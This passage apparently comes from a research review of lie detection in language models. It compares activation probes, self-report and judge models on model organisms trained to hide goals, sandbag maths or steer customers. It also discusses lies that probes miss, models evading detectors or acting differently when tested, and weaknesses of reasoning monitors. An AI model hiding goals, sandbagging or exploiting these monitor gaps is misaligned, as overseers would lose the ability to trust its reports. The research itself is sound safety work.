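In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on the Qwen3.6 versions of the same seven behaviours. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, either its own or another organism's, so a denial could be a lie or the truth. They removed the written reasoning, appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". As a baseline, they used the organism's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie.

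They also trained an eighth organism that steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. The last column of the table shows the share of lies the probe caught when the threshold allowed at most 2% false positives.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Own answer AUROC | Lies caught by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering certain researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
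| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Failing maths on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assuming the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The probe's AUROC exceeds 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, but its median AUROC of 0.91 is the same as that of the organisms' own answer probabilities. So on these lies, probing activations adds little to asking a follow-up question and reading the output. The probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. An average of ordinary linear probes had a median of 0.90, so the extra complexity made little difference here.

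High AUROCs can also coexist with many missed lies. In the median organism, the probe caught 40% of lies at the 2% threshold.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures, because Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. On similar control questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on the FIBS data reached between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so combining layers and tokens explains at least 0.09 of the gap. The rest, at most about 0.11, could come from the much larger training set, the wording of the questions or the choice of honest examples. In this comparison the probe also had access to the written reasoning, which reveals the goal in every lie, so it may have detected a contradiction within the text. The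 results in the table avoid that problem.

The Bird Labs organism shows how much a probe's output can depend on context. Its system prompt ends with a line that marks the user as either an enterprise or a free customer, and the model pursues the goal only for enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials with the enterprise line, but only 2% with the free line. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is serving free customers. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who questioned the model only in the free-customer context would learn nothing about the goal.

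They offer a similar explanation for the organism that fails maths on purpose. When the conversation contained an example of the organism answering a maths question badly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its goal. But it also put evidence of the goal into the text. The probe had trained almost entirely on contradictions of earlier text, which are easier to detect than a belief that appears nowhere in the text.

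### Falsehoods from ordinary training

Model organisms are artificial, so it helps that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied political falsehoods that nobody had trained the models to tell for an experiment. Probes detected these falsehoods almost perfectly on every model except the 2B Qwen3.5, where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

This is the only evidence here on how size affects the detection of trained falsehoods, and it supports the optimistic view. But detection was probably easier in this test than it would be in real use. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. For some models, the honest answers came from as few as two questions, so the probe could have responded to differences between topics. The judge's scores also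 don't establish that the model believed its false answers were false.

The Kimi K3 results also show that a probe can rank answers well and still have a poor threshold. The researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS conversations. At those thresholds, the two probes that combine many tokens and layers flagged every deceptive answer from Kimi K3. The average of linear probes flagged only 17%, even though its AUROC was at least 0.98.

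### New kinds of lie

A developer can't know what kind of lie a future model will tell, so a detector has to work on kinds missing from its training data. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell, found that detectors transferred poorly between kinds of lie and that many scored near chance.

Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues checked one part of the benchmark, in which Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about dangerous topics. A second model's answers differed from the answer key for 34% of the examples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all of these examples were mislabeled, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of (0.66 + 0.87) / 2, or about 77%.

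Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether detectors would transfer better if they learned from lies the models had generated themselves. The researchers, from Anthropic and the MATS training programme, used about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They asked each question neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction between the answers as a possible lie. A judge model then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

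Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. A detector trained on one kind of lie in which the model denies having an ability also worked on another kind of such denial, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. These detectors rely on the model's answers, so probes on its activations might still transfer better.

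Scale did help when the researchers simply asked models whether they had lied. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3 235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while the smallest models were near chance. However, some of the prompts told the model to lie, and any model that can read the prompt can easily spot those lies.

Hopkins and colleagues also describe a problem that scaling may not fix. They put a star next to the last option in a multiple-choice question, after examples in which the starred option was always right. Models often chose the starred option and then justified it with arguments about the question's subject matter. The part of the computation that produces the justification may have no access to the fact that the star influenced the choice. If so, the model encodes no lie for a detector to find, even though its explanation is false.

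A competition called Aletheia's Quest also tested transfer in July 2026. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers' three activation probes had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64, according to EleutherAI, which entered a team. The team later tried five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but was significantly reversed on at least one, scoring honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

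The team's best method without access to activations had an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.945 when the team had access to the models' internals. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from validation data that teams could test on repeatedly. Still, the small difference suggests that most of the performance came from having a judge, a Qwen3.5 model with only 9 billion parameters, read the conversation.

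A small judge could detect lies by much larger models because it had learned many of the same facts. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly five times out of five, and the other half wrongly every time. The researchers paired every question with an identical reply claiming not to know the answer, which was a lie for the half that Gemma had answered correctly. Three judge models detected the lies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although the wording of the replies gave no clues. The 9B judge's own ability to answer each question predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This method depends on the judge having learned roughly the same facts as the other model, so it should fail on a model that has learned things no judge has.

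### Questions that people cannot check

This limitation can also affect probes. They use the model's own knowledge, but someone still has to label their training data. A probe trained on human labels may learn to detect what people would believe instead of what the model has learned is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

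We can adapt the two-direction model of negation to show how this could happen. Let *t* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *b* be +1 for statements that a well-informed person would believe and −1 for the rest. Suppose a model encodes both features, so that

a = μ + tT + bB

People can label only the statements they are able to judge, and on those statements *t* and *b* are equal. The true ones differ from the false ones by 2(T + B), which is the direction a mass-mean probe learns. Where people would be wrong, *b* is −*t*, and the difference is 2(T − B). If T and B are perpendicular, the average difference in the probe's score is

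2(T + B) · 2(T − B) = 4(|T|² − |B|²)

The probe is right about these statements if truth is the more prominent feature, and reversed if human belief is.

This is the same condition as for negation, where the remedy is to add opposite statements to the training data. The equivalent here would be to add correctly labelled statements that people get wrong, but nobody can supply those labels. Common misconceptions help a little because experts know the right answers, but they only help separate truth from popular belief, not from expert belief. A good score on a test set isn't reassuring either, because people labelled the test set too.

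Greater capability could change the result in either direction. A larger model may represent truth more prominently, but Farquhar and colleagues expected powerful models to also represent people's beliefs more prominently. A model with more knowledge than its overseers will also process more statements for which the truth feature and the belief feature differ.

### Models that err on cue

Researchers can't test a probe on questions that nobody can answer, so they need a substitute for those questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In one addition task, for example, the model with Bob in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. The errors follow a rule, as a person's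 mistaken beliefs might, so a probe could learn the rule instead of the truth.

They trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models. Six of the base models were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This copies the situation of an overseer who can check only easy answers and wants to know whether to trust the model on hard ones. They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it recovered:

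share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Averaged across models and datasets, the ceiling was 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, reached 0.79 on questions harder than those it was trained on, recovering about three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions weren't harder.

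The choice of layer mattered again, because probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reaches 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on the training task. An overseer could apply this rule without knowing the answers to any hard questions.

Contrast-consistent search needs almost no labels, so it could in principle train on the hard questions directly. But it recovered only 15% of the gap when trained on everything, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions.

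The share recovered rose with the capability of the base model, which is the most direct support for extending the trend to questions people can't check. The score compares each probe with a ceiling for the same model, so a larger model doesn't score higher simply because it can answer more questions correctly. Most of the models come from the Pythia family, in which every size trained on the same text.

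However, the training may have made the task easier than the real problem. The models learned to give correct answers whenever Alice appeared, which could have made truth unusually prominent in their activations. This training requires known answers, so nobody can use it to train a superhuman model on questions that people can't answer. The hard questions were also only relatively hard. In the addition task, they were sums with larger numbers.

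In their main experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the share recovered by mass-mean probes fell from 68% to 57%. Developers usually train all of a frontier model's weights, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how these probes would perform on one.

The researchers also tried to detect untruthful behaviour without working out which answer is right. They recorded the probe's output at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them, and measured each new example's distance from the centre. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, and the result varied little between models. On three datasets where Bob and Alice behave similarly, the AUROC was still between 0.78 and 0.85 for logistic regression probes.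 Some of the signal may therefore come from the change of name, a cue that would be absent when a real model is untruthful.

### Models that work against the detector

None of these experiments trains a model to evade the probe that checks it, but a developer could do this by accident. If a company retrains a model whenever a detector flags a lie, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. In the preference-training experiments, some undetected deception remained even in the largest Llama, despite a highly accurate detector.

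A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues point out that such a model could lie in obvious ways while researchers test their detectors, then lie more subtly after release. Nobody seems to have studied this in lie detection, although models have behaved differently under evaluation in other settings. If this happens, better detection of prompted lies in larger models could be a misleading guide to how well detectors would work after release.

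Testing lie detectors also involves a circularity. To show that a test example is a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets of verified lies therefore include only lies that some method can already catch. They would leave out the lies of a model that conceals its beliefs from all current methods, so measured detection rates are likely to be too high for the cases that matter most.

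### What frontier developers can use now

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could justify a confident claim about one model, such as that there is a less than 5% chance the model believes it has a certain goal. The weak hope is that detectors add useful evidence to other kinds of audit.

Current probes are far from accurate enough to fulfill the strong hope. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies having one. The best probe was 91% accurate on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study. If a detector is that accurate on both lies and honest denials, and it classifies the denial as honest, the probability of a hidden goal falls to 9%. At 65%, the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy on trained lies, the probability falls only to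 35%. Repeating the question helps only if the detector's errors are independent, which is unlikely when the same probe is used on the same model.

The weak hope looks more realistic, especially for monitoring AI agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with a monitor based on Kimi K3 in agent tests, using thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps. In episodes where the agent had begun a secret task, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than the monitor. Probes also take far less compute to run. But a system prompt had told the agents to pursue these tasks, so this is again evidence about prompted behaviour.

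Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are the obvious alternative to activation-based methods, and they did best on the trained lies. But they may become less useful as models improve, which would make activation-based methods more necessary. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

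Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

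Tools of this general kind can perform unevenly. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested an activation oracle, a model trained to answer natural-language questions about another model's activations, on their eight organisms. With at most 2% false positives, it detected 99% of the lies about Bird Labs and 92% of those from the organism that assumes its users are women, but 13% of those from the organism that flatters certain researchers and 6% of those from the one that fails maths on purpose.
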